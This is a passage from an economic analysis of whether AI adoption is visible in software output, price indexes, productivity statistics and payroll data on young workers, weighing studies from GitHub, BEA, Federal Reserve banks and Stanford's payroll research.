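GitHub's commit counts suggest a much larger rise. Its *Octoverse* report counts nearly 1 billion commits in 2025, up 25% on the year before. In April 2026 the company's chief operating officer put the rate at 275 million a week, which Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) presented as a fourteenfold rise. The busiest month mentioned for 2025 was August, with almost 100 million commits, or about 23 million a week. Reaching the April rate from there would have required twelvefold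 growth in eight months.

Other GitHub figures rose much less. Weekly use of its service for running automated tests and similar jobs roughly doubled between 2025 and April 2026. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* shows code contributions to public projects in other countries growing by 16% in the first quarter of 2026, which was fast but below the 21% of spring 2020. The two commit totals may count different things, or agents may save their work in many tiny steps. A jump in commits alone is therefore weak evidence that more software is being produced.

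App stores record products that have reached the public. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Monthly releases in Google's store had been falling for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but their growth began in 2024, before the new agents arrived. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

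| Series | Pattern | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer at one firm | Slope change | From mid-2025 |
| Merged pull requests on public GitHub | Slope change | Early 2025 |
| New repositories on public GitHub | Smaller slope change | Early 2025 |
| New Apple apps | Slope change | During 2025 |
| New Google apps | Slope change, from decline to mild growth | January 2025 |
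| New Chrome extensions | Slope change | 2024 |
| New SourceForge software | Neither | – |
| Use of new apps in their first three months | Neither | – |

None of these series shows a clear level shift, even though individual developers' output often rose abruptly when they adopted a tool.

### Use, revenue and price

Demirer, Musolff and Yang added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. Many of the additional apps had almost no users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

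The researchers conclude that the new apps didn't even give people choices better suited to their tastes. That seems too strong, because if releases on Apple's app store doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings still rose by a third.

For comparison, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, whose work Imas summarises, found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and that average quality fell. They still estimate that readers could eventually gain, because some of the additional books are good.

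Limited demand could also keep use flat. People have only so much time for apps, and they find them through search rankings and recommendations that don't expand with the number of products. Better apps would then take users from older ones without raising total use. Use may also rise later, since the data cover little more than a year of agent use.

Neither study measures software revenue or prices, and the app data leave out software that firms buy or build for themselves. Revenue would be an ambiguous signal anyway. If developers sold 10% more software but competition cut prices by 20%, revenue would fall by 12%.

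The available evidence on revenue covers broader sectors. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 executives in which AI's implied effect on revenue per worker in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services. The executives thought they had gained considerably more.

### What carries over to other sectors

The software case suggests looking for a jump in direct measures of the work, then checking the next step that depends on people. If AI suddenly became good at drafting contracts, the number of drafts would rise first. Signed contracts would rise only as fast as lawyers could check the drafts, so a growing queue for a partner's approval might be an earlier sign than anything in the firm's accounts. But few sectors publish such records, and most official statistics cover only the late stages of production.

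The speed of the change in software is probably a poor guide to other sectors. A developer can install an AI tool in minutes, run automated tests on what it writes and distribute the result at almost no cost. Even within software, at the firm that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank or hospital that runs on decades-old systems may have more in common with the older repositories.

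The steep loss between activity and output may not occur in other sectors either, because in some jobs AI helps directly with the final product. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Imas reports that agents resolved 14 to 15% more issues per hour, and the less experienced ones 30 to 35% more. A resolved issue is close to what the customer wants, so there are few later stages at which the gain could shrink.

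But customers don't have more problems just because support is more efficient. If the number of issues stayed the same, a 15% productivity gain would let the employer cut agents' hours by 13% without changing the count of resolved issues.

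## What output, productivity and prices would show

For most sectors, statisticians estimate how much a sector produced from what its customers paid. Few official statistics count units of work, such as resolved support issues or merged pull requests. A jump in AI use can therefore make a sector more productive without showing clearly in its published output, and part of the gain can appear in a different sector.

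### From revenue to output

Statisticians divide a sector's revenue by a deflator, the price index for what the sector sells, to get its real gross output. They then subtract what the sector bought from other sectors, such as materials, electricity and consultants' time, after adjusting that for prices too. The remainder is real value added:

V = R/P - M/Q

Here R is revenue, P is the deflator, M is spending on purchased inputs, and Q is the price index for those inputs. Dividing V by hours worked gives the usual measure of a sector's labour productivity.

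If revenue rises by 5% and the deflator by 3%, real gross output rises by about 2%. If the deflator had risen by only 1%, the same revenue growth would have meant real growth of about 4%. Statisticians don't observe real output directly, so any error in the deflator causes an error in the productivity figures.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles these accounts, and BEA's *Research Spotlight* notes that they have no separate line for AI. Analysts have to infer AI's effect from totals that also reflect every other influence, and they often wait a long time for the data. For example, BEA (2026) added 2024 figures to its account of the sources of growth in each industry only in April 2026.

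### Prices and revenue in the hypothetical sector

In the hypothetical sector described earlier, the jump in adoption cuts labour per unit of output by 3% and unit costs by 1.8%, ignoring the cost of the AI. The effect on prices depends on how much of this saving firms pass on to customers.

If firms pass on the whole saving, prices fall by about 1.8%. How much more customers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. Real output rises by about 1.8% times the elasticity, and revenue rises only if the elasticity is greater than 1. If firms keep the whole saving, neither prices nor the quantity sold changes.

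| Saving passed on | Elasticity of demand | Price | Real output | Revenue | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | -1.8% | +0.9% | -0.9% | +3.1% |
| All | 1 | -1.8% | +1.8% | 0% | +3.1% |
| All | 2 | -1.8% | +3.7% | +1.8% | +3.1% |
| None | Any | 0% | 0% | 0% | +3.1% |

Flat prices or flat revenue therefore don't rule out a jump. In the last row both are flat, and the gain goes into profits. If costs were 90% of the sector's revenue before the jump, its profit margin rises from 10% to 11.6%. Output per hour rises by 3.1% in every row, although the elasticity also affects how many people the sector employs.

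Even if firms passed on a saving in full, it would be hard to see in prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses data for 61 US industries, in which output prices rose by an average of about 2.3% a year from 1997 to 2023. If a sector on that path cut its prices by 1.8% relative to trend, its price index would still rise by about 0.5% that year. Cheaper energy or weak demand could easily slow price growth by as much.

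### Quality that the deflator misses

If prices in the hypothetical sector fall by 1.8% but the deflator stays flat, measured real output is 1.8% too low. Measured productivity then rises by 1.2% instead of 3.1%, which leaves out more than half of the gain.

Deflators can miss quality improvements in consumer software. The US consumer price index uses the matched-model method, which follows the same product from month to month. This captures better quality indirectly, because sellers usually discount the old version when a better one comes out. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, explain that this works less well for subscriptions, which suppliers update continuously. There may be no old version to discount, and the index makes no explicit adjustment for software quality. If a supplier adds AI to a spreadsheet program and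 charges 10% more, the index can record a 10% price rise even if the program has become 20% more useful.

Fixed-fee subscriptions can also distort the price index. When customers use the AI features more, the supplier's computing costs rise, and it may raise the fee to cover them. The index counts the whole increase as inflation, even though customers are paying more because they are getting more.

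The price index for software and accessories in US consumer spending fell by about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose by about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, a record annualised rate of 73%. Part of the rise came from flash drives, which are also covered by the consumer price index behind the series. Their price had risen by about 70% as AI data centres bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that flash drives and blank discs caused between a tenth and a quarter of the overall increase.

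In one of their scenarios, correcting for this mismatch and for better quality removes well over half of the rise. They estimated quality partly from new AI models' improvement on various tests, which may be a poor measure of what a spreadsheet user gains. The correction is therefore very uncertain, and the official figure is too.

Firms may gain from AI mainly by improving quality. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs. In the hypothetical sector, the gains come mainly from cutting costs. If its firms had instead used AI to give customers better service at the same price and with the same staff, a deflator not adjusted for quality would hide the entire improvement.

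### Services billed by the hour

Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. For example, suppose a law firm charges $300 an hour, and AI cuts the time a contract takes from ten hours to six. The client now pays $1,800 instead of $3,000.

Suppose a law firm bills by the hour, and AI lets it produce the same contracts in 40% fewer hours at the same hourly rate. Its revenue falls by 40%. If the deflator follows the price of a contract, it also falls by 40%, so real output is unchanged and output per hour rises by 67%. If the deflator follows the hourly rate, it doesn't move, so real output appears to fall by 40%, in line with hours, and productivity appears unchanged. The large improvement in productivity could then be mistaken for a collapse in demand for legal services.

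Statisticians can also change how they measure these prices. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reports that BEA decided to calculate consumer prices differently for legal services, software and portfolio management, starting with the revisions of 30 September 2026. The new methods may well be better, but AI could plausibly affect all three categories, and anyone comparing figures from before and after the revision could mistake the new method for a change in the market.

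### When the gain appears in the supplier's sector

The calculations so far assume that the AI is free. Suppose instead that the hypothetical sector has revenue of 100 and buys inputs worth 30, so its value added is 70. The jump in adoption saves it 1.8 in wages, and AI suppliers charge 1.2 for their systems. If prices and output don't change, value added falls to 68.8 while hours fall by 3%, so value added per hour rises by only 1.3%. If the suppliers charged the full 1.8, value added per hour would rise by 0.4%.

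The rest of the gain becomes revenue for the suppliers. It stays in the national total if they are domestic, but a country that imports its AI would lose it. Gross output per hour in the sector that uses the AI would still show the full 3.1%, because it doesn't subtract purchased inputs. An analyst who suspects a jump should look at both gross output and value added per hour.

Most US AI suppliers belong to the information sector or sell through companies that do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. This makes the information sector's productivity hard to interpret.

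The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) calculates that real output per worker in information rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose by only 2.2%. The St. Louis Fed considers it possible that these are early gains from AI, but one year of fast growth may not be the start of a trend. The sector also includes data centres and software publishers, which sell AI as well as using it, so a boom in AI sales could produce the same figures even if nobody in the sector worked differently.

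### Have the prices of exposed services fallen?

Software producer prices have risen, even though developers' heavy use of AI might be expected to lower them. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that producer prices for application software were 8.5% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase since the series began in 1998. Some of this increase may reflect better quality that the index misses. Software companies also have to pay for the computing power behind their AI features, so AI may be making software cheaper to write but more expensive to run.

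FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026), which covers the software that US businesses invest in, fell from 91.1 at the end of 2024 to 86.4 in the second quarter of 2025. That 5% drop in half a year is about twice the usual pace for consumer software. But the index rose to 87.9 in the next quarter, so the drop looks more like noise than a lasting effect of cheaper programming.

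AI could be lowering the cost of services while spending on building it raises prices elsewhere. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) uses an index built from AI patents, investment and data-centre activity to estimate that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025. An analyst would therefore do better to compare the price of an AI-exposed service with the prices of other services than to wait for it to fall.

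Highfill and Samuels ask whether, in 2022 and 2023, prices departed further from trend in the quarter of industries that used AI most, according to Census surveys, than in other industries.

| Average yearly growth in output prices | Before 2022 | 2022 and 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

One statistically significant estimate puts price growth in AI-intensive industries 2.3 percentage points a year lower than it would otherwise have been. Yet prices in these industries rose faster than before. The estimated difference comes entirely from the other industries, where inflation sped up much more.

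That makes AI an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and these were years of unusually high inflation that hit some industries much harder than others. Part of the gap came from labour costs, mostly for workers without a degree. Before 2022, these workers accounted for 19% of output in the other industries and 9% in the AI-intensive ones, so a rise in their pay would have widened the gap even without AI. The AI-intensive group also has only 11 industries. Highfill and Samuels don't claim to have shown that AI caused the difference.

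None of this amounts to an unusual, lasting fall in the price of an exposed service.

### The productivity J-curve

A jump in AI adoption could also show up late in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the theory of the productivity J-curve to explain why important technologies often seem disappointing at first. Syverson (2026) describes how firms have to train workers, restructure and design new processes before they can use AI well. This work is an investment because it will make the firm more productive for years. But when staff redesign the organisation, the statistics include their hours and not what they produce, whereas an office built by the same staff would count as output.

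To see how this affects a jump, suppose an adopter in the hypothetical sector needs 90 hours for work that used to take 100, but its staff also spend time reorganising in the first year.

| Hours spent reorganising, per 100 hours of earlier work | Sector productivity in the first year | Sector productivity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.1% | +3.1% |
| 10 | 0% | +3.1% |
| 20 | -2.9% | +3.1% |

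All of these changes are relative to the level before the jump. With 10 hours of reorganising, the gain appears a year late. With 20 hours, productivity first falls, then rises by 6.2% from its low point. Measuring only that rise would make AI's effect look twice as large as it was.

The theory also predicts that statisticians will later overstate growth in total factor productivity, which is output divided by all inputs combined. The new processes work like capital, but statisticians don't count them as capital, so the output from these processes looks like a gain in efficiency. Output per hour doesn't have this problem, although part of its rise is a return on the earlier spending.

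Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that for earlier technologies productivity could stay understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%. If that is true of AI, slow productivity growth is weak evidence of whether AI is working. The theory is therefore hard to test, because a sector that had adopted AI without benefit would have the same flat productivity as one in the middle of a valuable reorganisation. We could tell them apart only with separate evidence, such as records of how much time staff spend on training and redesign.

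Some direct evidence comes from US factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses from 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had productivity 1.33 percentage points lower. This estimate could be misleading because early adopters may be the plants with the most to gain. To address this, the researchers compared plants by whether a lack of AI skills had held them back, and the estimated loss grew to around 60 percentage points.

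A loss of 60 points is hard to believe as a typical result, and it applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the skills. The direction is more credible than the size, since the loss also appears when comparing the same plants over time. Plants using AI accumulated more half-finished goods, which suggests real disruption and not just investment that the accounts miss. Older firms also neglected established management practices, and this neglect explained about a third of their loss.

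Among plants that survived, those that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster in revenue, employment and output per worker up to 2021. There is some evidence for both the early dip and the later gain, but it comes from factory systems that predate current chatbots. Office work may need less reorganising, or a different kind.

### Productivity across industries

Syverson estimates that US productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. If AI were responsible, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most.

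*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, combines quarterly productivity data for each industry with adoption rates from BTOS. It compares the 2010s with the third quarter of 2022 through the second quarter of 2025. To see how widespread the growth was, it ranks industries by their contribution to productivity growth and adds up the contributions, starting from the lowest. The running total becomes positive only once industries producing about 64% of the economy's value added are included. A few industries account for most of the net gain, including retail, which uses little AI.

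Across industries, each additional 10 percentage points of adoption was associated with about 2 points more productivity growth a year, and adoption accounted for 19% of the differences in growth. But this relationship is too strong to be mainly an effect of AI. In the hypothetical sector, where every adopter saves a generous 10% of its labour, 10 points more adoption gives a one-time productivity gain of about 1%. It seems more likely that industries with fast-growing productivity were also quick to adopt AI.

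Comparing each industry with its own past avoids some of this problem. Çakır Melek and Miller measured how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s, and found that adoption accounted for only about 3% of the differences between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's. But a contribution depends on an industry's size as well as its growth, so a small sector could grow much faster than before and still contribute little.

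Syverson made a similar comparison between 2007–19 and 2019–25, with adoption rates weighted by employment. Sectors with more AI contributed more than before, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. It became more than twice as strong when Syverson left out retail, which had sped up a lot with little AI. Syverson admits that this is risky. Retail is evidence against the theory that AI explains the pickup, so leaving it out would make the theory look stronger even if it were wrong.

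Soto and colleagues grouped sectors by exposure to AI instead of adoption. Their most exposed group consists of information, finance, and professional and business services, and the least exposed includes construction, transport and utilities. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but the pattern in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. The comparison is worth repeating because a jump in AI adoption in the exposed sectors should widen the gap between the groups, though the gap had not clearly widened by mid-2026.

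The best support for an effect comes from a study that Keynes describes in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed asked workers to estimate how much time AI saves them, then compared the answers with each industry's productivity growth since the release of ChatGPT, measured relative to its 2015 to 2019 trend. Productivity growth had risen more in industries where workers reported saving more time, and the relationship was slightly stronger with data through the third quarter of 2025.

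This is better evidence than a comparison of growth rates, because it accounts for industries that were already growing fast. But workers may misjudge how much time they save, or spend the saved time on things that don't add to output. The pandemic also fell between the two periods and affected industries very differently. Keynes adds that Tera Allas, an adviser at the consultancy McKinsey, found no sign of unusually fast productivity growth in the British industries that had adopted AI.

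In two BEA studies, the estimated links between AI and economic performance depended on the choice of data and dates. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, divided each industry by state and found that output had grown more since 2020 where more workers used AI frequently. The pattern disappeared when they used BTOS adoption rates for whole industries. Their measure of AI use comes from 2025 and 2026, while the output data end in 2024, so the growth may have led to the AI use. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

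### What happened in 2025

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has started to raise US productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. The government had just revised job growth down by about 403,000 while output seemed strong, so fewer people had apparently produced more. He believes the economy is moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but accepts that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend will take several more quarters. He also has a business interest in the matter, because he co-founded a company that helps firms introduce AI.

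His estimate used economic growth of 3.7% a year in the last quarter of 2025. The official figure, released on 20 February 2026, was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. This difference alone makes output at the end of the year about 0.6% lower than he estimated. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, a reprint from The Economist, put productivity growth for the year at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

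Imas had seen no effect of AI in the national data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's note, gives official productivity growth of 2.9% for the year to the first quarter of 2026. These figures make Brynjolfsson's number more plausible than it was in February, but they don't show what caused the growth.

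Fast productivity growth has several possible explanations other than AI use. Building data centres adds a lot to output and needs few workers, so investment in AI can raise measured productivity even if nobody uses the AI. The Economist cites San Francisco Fed research in which underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding this effect. It adds that stricter immigration policy raised average productivity by removing workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low. Keynes suggests that uncertainty about tariffs may have made firms reluctant to hire.

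The main objection to crediting AI with the recent pickup in productivity growth is timing. Carollo and colleagues, in a paper published in November 2026 but mostly based on analysis done in June, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects factors from before generative AI spread. Syverson agrees that AI probably didn't start the pickup, since AI investment was still small at the time, but thinks AI may be contributing now. The dates also don't fit a J-curve well, in which productivity is weak while firms invest and then recovers, because growth was already faster in 2022.

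The disagreement partly depends on what counts as AI. Keynes describes a study by Jonathan Haskel and others that starts in 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. Haskel's team estimates that producing and using software accounted for as much as half of the rise in US productivity growth between 2012–17 and 2017–24. Most software isn't AI, so this is a generous upper limit on AI's contribution, but software could explain an acceleration that began before ChatGPT.

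Bove (2026) quotes San Francisco Fed researchers who think the US may be in the early stages of a boom that "will only become clear in retrospect", as it was in the mid-1990s. A jump in one sector would be even harder to see in the national figures. If the hypothetical sector supplied 5% of the economy's output, its 3.1% gain would raise national productivity by about 0.15%, much less than the 0.8 percentage points by which early estimates of national productivity growth in 2025 differed.

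## What employment, pay and labour shares would show

If an industry needs less labour after adopting AI, its payrolls may show the change sooner than its output figures. Employers know whom they pay and how much, while statisticians must estimate real output from revenue and prices. But payrolls are hard to interpret, because a firm that needs fewer hours for each unit of work may end up with fewer employees or more, depending on how much its customers buy.

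### The labour share in the hypothetical sector

A sector's labour share is the part of its income that it pays to workers:

labour share = w × H / Y

Here w is average hourly pay, H is hours worked, and Y is the sector's income, which is its value added before adjusting for prices.

In the hypothetical sector, the jump in adoption cuts labour per unit of output by 3%. Suppose for simplicity that the sector at first buys nothing from other sectors, so all its revenue is income. Of every 100 units of income, 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of the firms, buildings and equipment. If pay doesn't change, the wage bill for the same output falls from 60 to 58.2. The labour share then depends on who gets the 1.8 that the firms save.

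| What happens to the saving | Wage bill | Income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms keep it | 58.2 | 100 | 58.2% |
| Customers get it through lower prices | 58.2 | 98.2 | 59.3% |
| AI suppliers charge all of it | 58.2 | 98.2 | 59.3% |
| Workers get it through higher pay | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Competition cuts prices by 4% | 58.2 | 96 | 60.6% |

In the last row, prices fall by more than costs, so owners lose and the labour share rises. It can also rise for a while if firms spend many hours reorganising. In the earlier example where adopters spend 20 hours reorganising for every 100 hours of work, the sector's labour share rises to 61.8% in the first year if pay and prices don't change.

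A fall in the labour share can also have causes other than AI. If a sector raises its prices by 3.1% and leaves pay unchanged, its labour share drops from 60% to 58.2%, the same fall as when firms adopt AI and keep the saving.

### When employment rises

If firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 0.982 of its old level. With an elasticity of demand of ε, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 0.982^(-ε). Each unit takes 0.97 of the hours it used to, so employment changes by a factor of

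0.97 × 0.982^(-ε)

This equals 1 when ε is ln 0.97 / ln 0.982, or about 1.7.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in quantity sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.9% | -2.1% |
| 1 | +1.8% | -1.2% |
| 1.7 | +3.1% | 0% |
| 3 | +5.6% | +2.4% |

If firms keep the saving instead, customers buy no more than before and employment falls by the full 3%.

The break-even elasticity is roughly 1 divided by labour's share of costs, because that share determines how much of a labour saving reaches the price. It would be 1.25 in a sector where labour makes up 80% of costs and 3.3 where it makes up 30%. An analyst who doesn't know the sector's actual elasticity can't predict whether employment should rise or fall. Neither the sign nor the size of a change in employment or the labour share is enough to identify an adoption jump.

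### Hiring first, then headcount, then pay

The order in which the series move may be more informative. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom leave and are replaced each month. It now needs only 970 and wants to avoid dismissals, so it hires 15 people a month for six months. In the first month, hiring is down 25% but headcount only 0.5%. After six months, headcount is down 3% and hiring is nearly back to normal. A lasting fall in headcount therefore appears in hiring as a temporary dip, which an analyst has to detect within those months. Monthly hiring also fluctuates more than headcount, which makes the dip harder to distinguish from noise and removes some of the advantage of hiring moving first.

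Young workers' employment is especially sensitive to hiring. If 100 employees aged 22 to 25 are spread evenly across those ages, 25 turn 26 and leave the group each year, so it keeps its size only if 25 others join. If 20 join, the group shrinks by 5% in a year without any dismissals.

Pay probably reacts last. Employers usually review salaries once a year and seldom cut them, so weaker demand for workers affects pay slowly, through smaller raises and lower offers to new staff. Average pay can even rise. If a firm has 10 juniors earning $60,000 and 90 seniors earning $100,000, average pay is $96,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $97,900 without anyone getting a raise.

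Hiring could fall before a firm uses AI, if managers expect to need fewer people soon. There is some evidence against this. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do came to think it could automate more white-collar work, but didn't change their hiring plans to match.

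### The payroll evidence

The most detailed data on these series come from ADP, which runs payrolls for over 26 million workers at US firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 of these firms, which had 4.6 million employees with a known occupation when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by AI exposure and publishes new figures each month with ADP Research. The table combines the lab's June note with June figures from ADP Research and July figures from Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*.

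| Growth in employment per year | Ages 22–25, most exposed | Ages 22–25, least exposed | All ages, most exposed | All ages, least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, November 2022 to April 2026 | -3.8% | +2.0% | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Year to June 2026 | -4.3% | 0% | -0.2% | +0.6% |
| Year to July 2026 | -3.0% | 0% | +0.1% | +1.1% |

The differences are modest for workers of all ages combined but large for the youngest. In July 2026, the most exposed group of the youngest workers was smaller than a year earlier for the 34th month in a row.

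*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses a similar sample in more depth. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, taken together, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

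The sequence of changes is roughly what we would expect if employers had cut back on juniors. Differences in hiring opened the gap, while separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Pay has hardly moved. Because a change in who works at a firm can distort average pay, the researchers looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires, and found only small differences between exposed and other occupations. They had data only on base salaries, so they would have missed any cut in bonuses or share awards.

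The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them instead of working through the tasks with it. With the other kinds of use held constant, employment at ages 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less in an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure. The effect shrank steadily with age.

None of this looks like a jump. The shortfall reached 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and grew by another four points in the following 11. Its growth slowed from about 5.6 points a year to 4.4, although AI coding agents improved sharply during the second period. The monthly readings also show a slowdown. The gap in growth rates between the most and least exposed young workers has averaged 5.8 points since 2022, but only 3 to 4.3 points in the two latest years. Part of the reason is that growth has stopped in the least exposed jobs as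 well, which suggests that something besides AI is holding back young workers.

The latest update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, from October 2026, shows this most clearly for women. Over the past year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed. The least exposed occupations have only 6.4% of all workers in the sample, so the 3.6% figure may be unreliable.

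A gap of this size would be hard to see in sector totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7.4% of the sample, and roughly 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the 19% shortfall applies to about 4% of all workers. If no other workers filled the gap, total employment would be about 0.8% lower after three and a half years. The pattern also extends beyond one sector. It barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

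The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. It contains too many large firms and no new ones, because it follows the same firms over time. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The change in the survey was small enough to be chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement*, that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects new population weights in the survey. A smaller household survey examined by the Dallas Fed also shows some decline in employment between November 2022 and September 2025 for workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations.

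### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many estimates of AI's effect on junior hiring really measure the effect of the shift to working from home since 2020. Juniors need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder remotely, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. The rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for home working is 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank occupations identically.

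Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. For remote work, two standard deviations is roughly the difference between carpenters and financial analysts. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025 than similar firms.

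Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with payroll data. The next table gives their estimates of how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed, after adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation.

| Allowing for | Difference, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | -17.9 points |
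| Sensitivity to interest rates | -17.8 points |
| Remote work | -15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | -9.1 points |
| All three | -8.0 points |

The two teams may disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and identified junior workers by position, while the payroll study identified them by age. The most useful cases for settling this are occupations with high AI exposure that can't easily be done from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed of these occupations, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

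Remote work and AI may also have worked together. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, a model that controls for remote work also removes part of AI's effect. AI could then still explain declines in recent years, but not any that came before the technology.

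Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Controlling for it halves the estimate, but AI may be most useful for the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case low demand for graduates is part of its effect. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few comparisons between occupations with similar shares of graduates but different exposure to AI. With all three factors included, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -19 to +3 points, which is consistent with either a large effect of AI or none.

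### Declines before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues measure unemployment risk, the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in an occupation divided by the number working in it. They calculate it monthly from January 2015 to October 2025 for 22 broad occupational groups in every state. Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a much lower risk than others. That gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and then stabilised. If AI were the cause, the gap should have kept narrowing.

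They suggest that part of the answer is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. Exposed occupations appear to show a large effect after ChatGPT's release when the model leaves out interest rates. The effect disappears when the model lets interest rates affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations.

However, unemployment claims are a poor measure of a hiring slowdown. Graduates who never find a first job usually can't claim, so the series would hardly move even if employers stopped hiring juniors altogether. Frank and colleagues recognise this, and their second dataset is stronger evidence against AI as the explanation. In more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, they found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the decline again began before ChatGPT's release.

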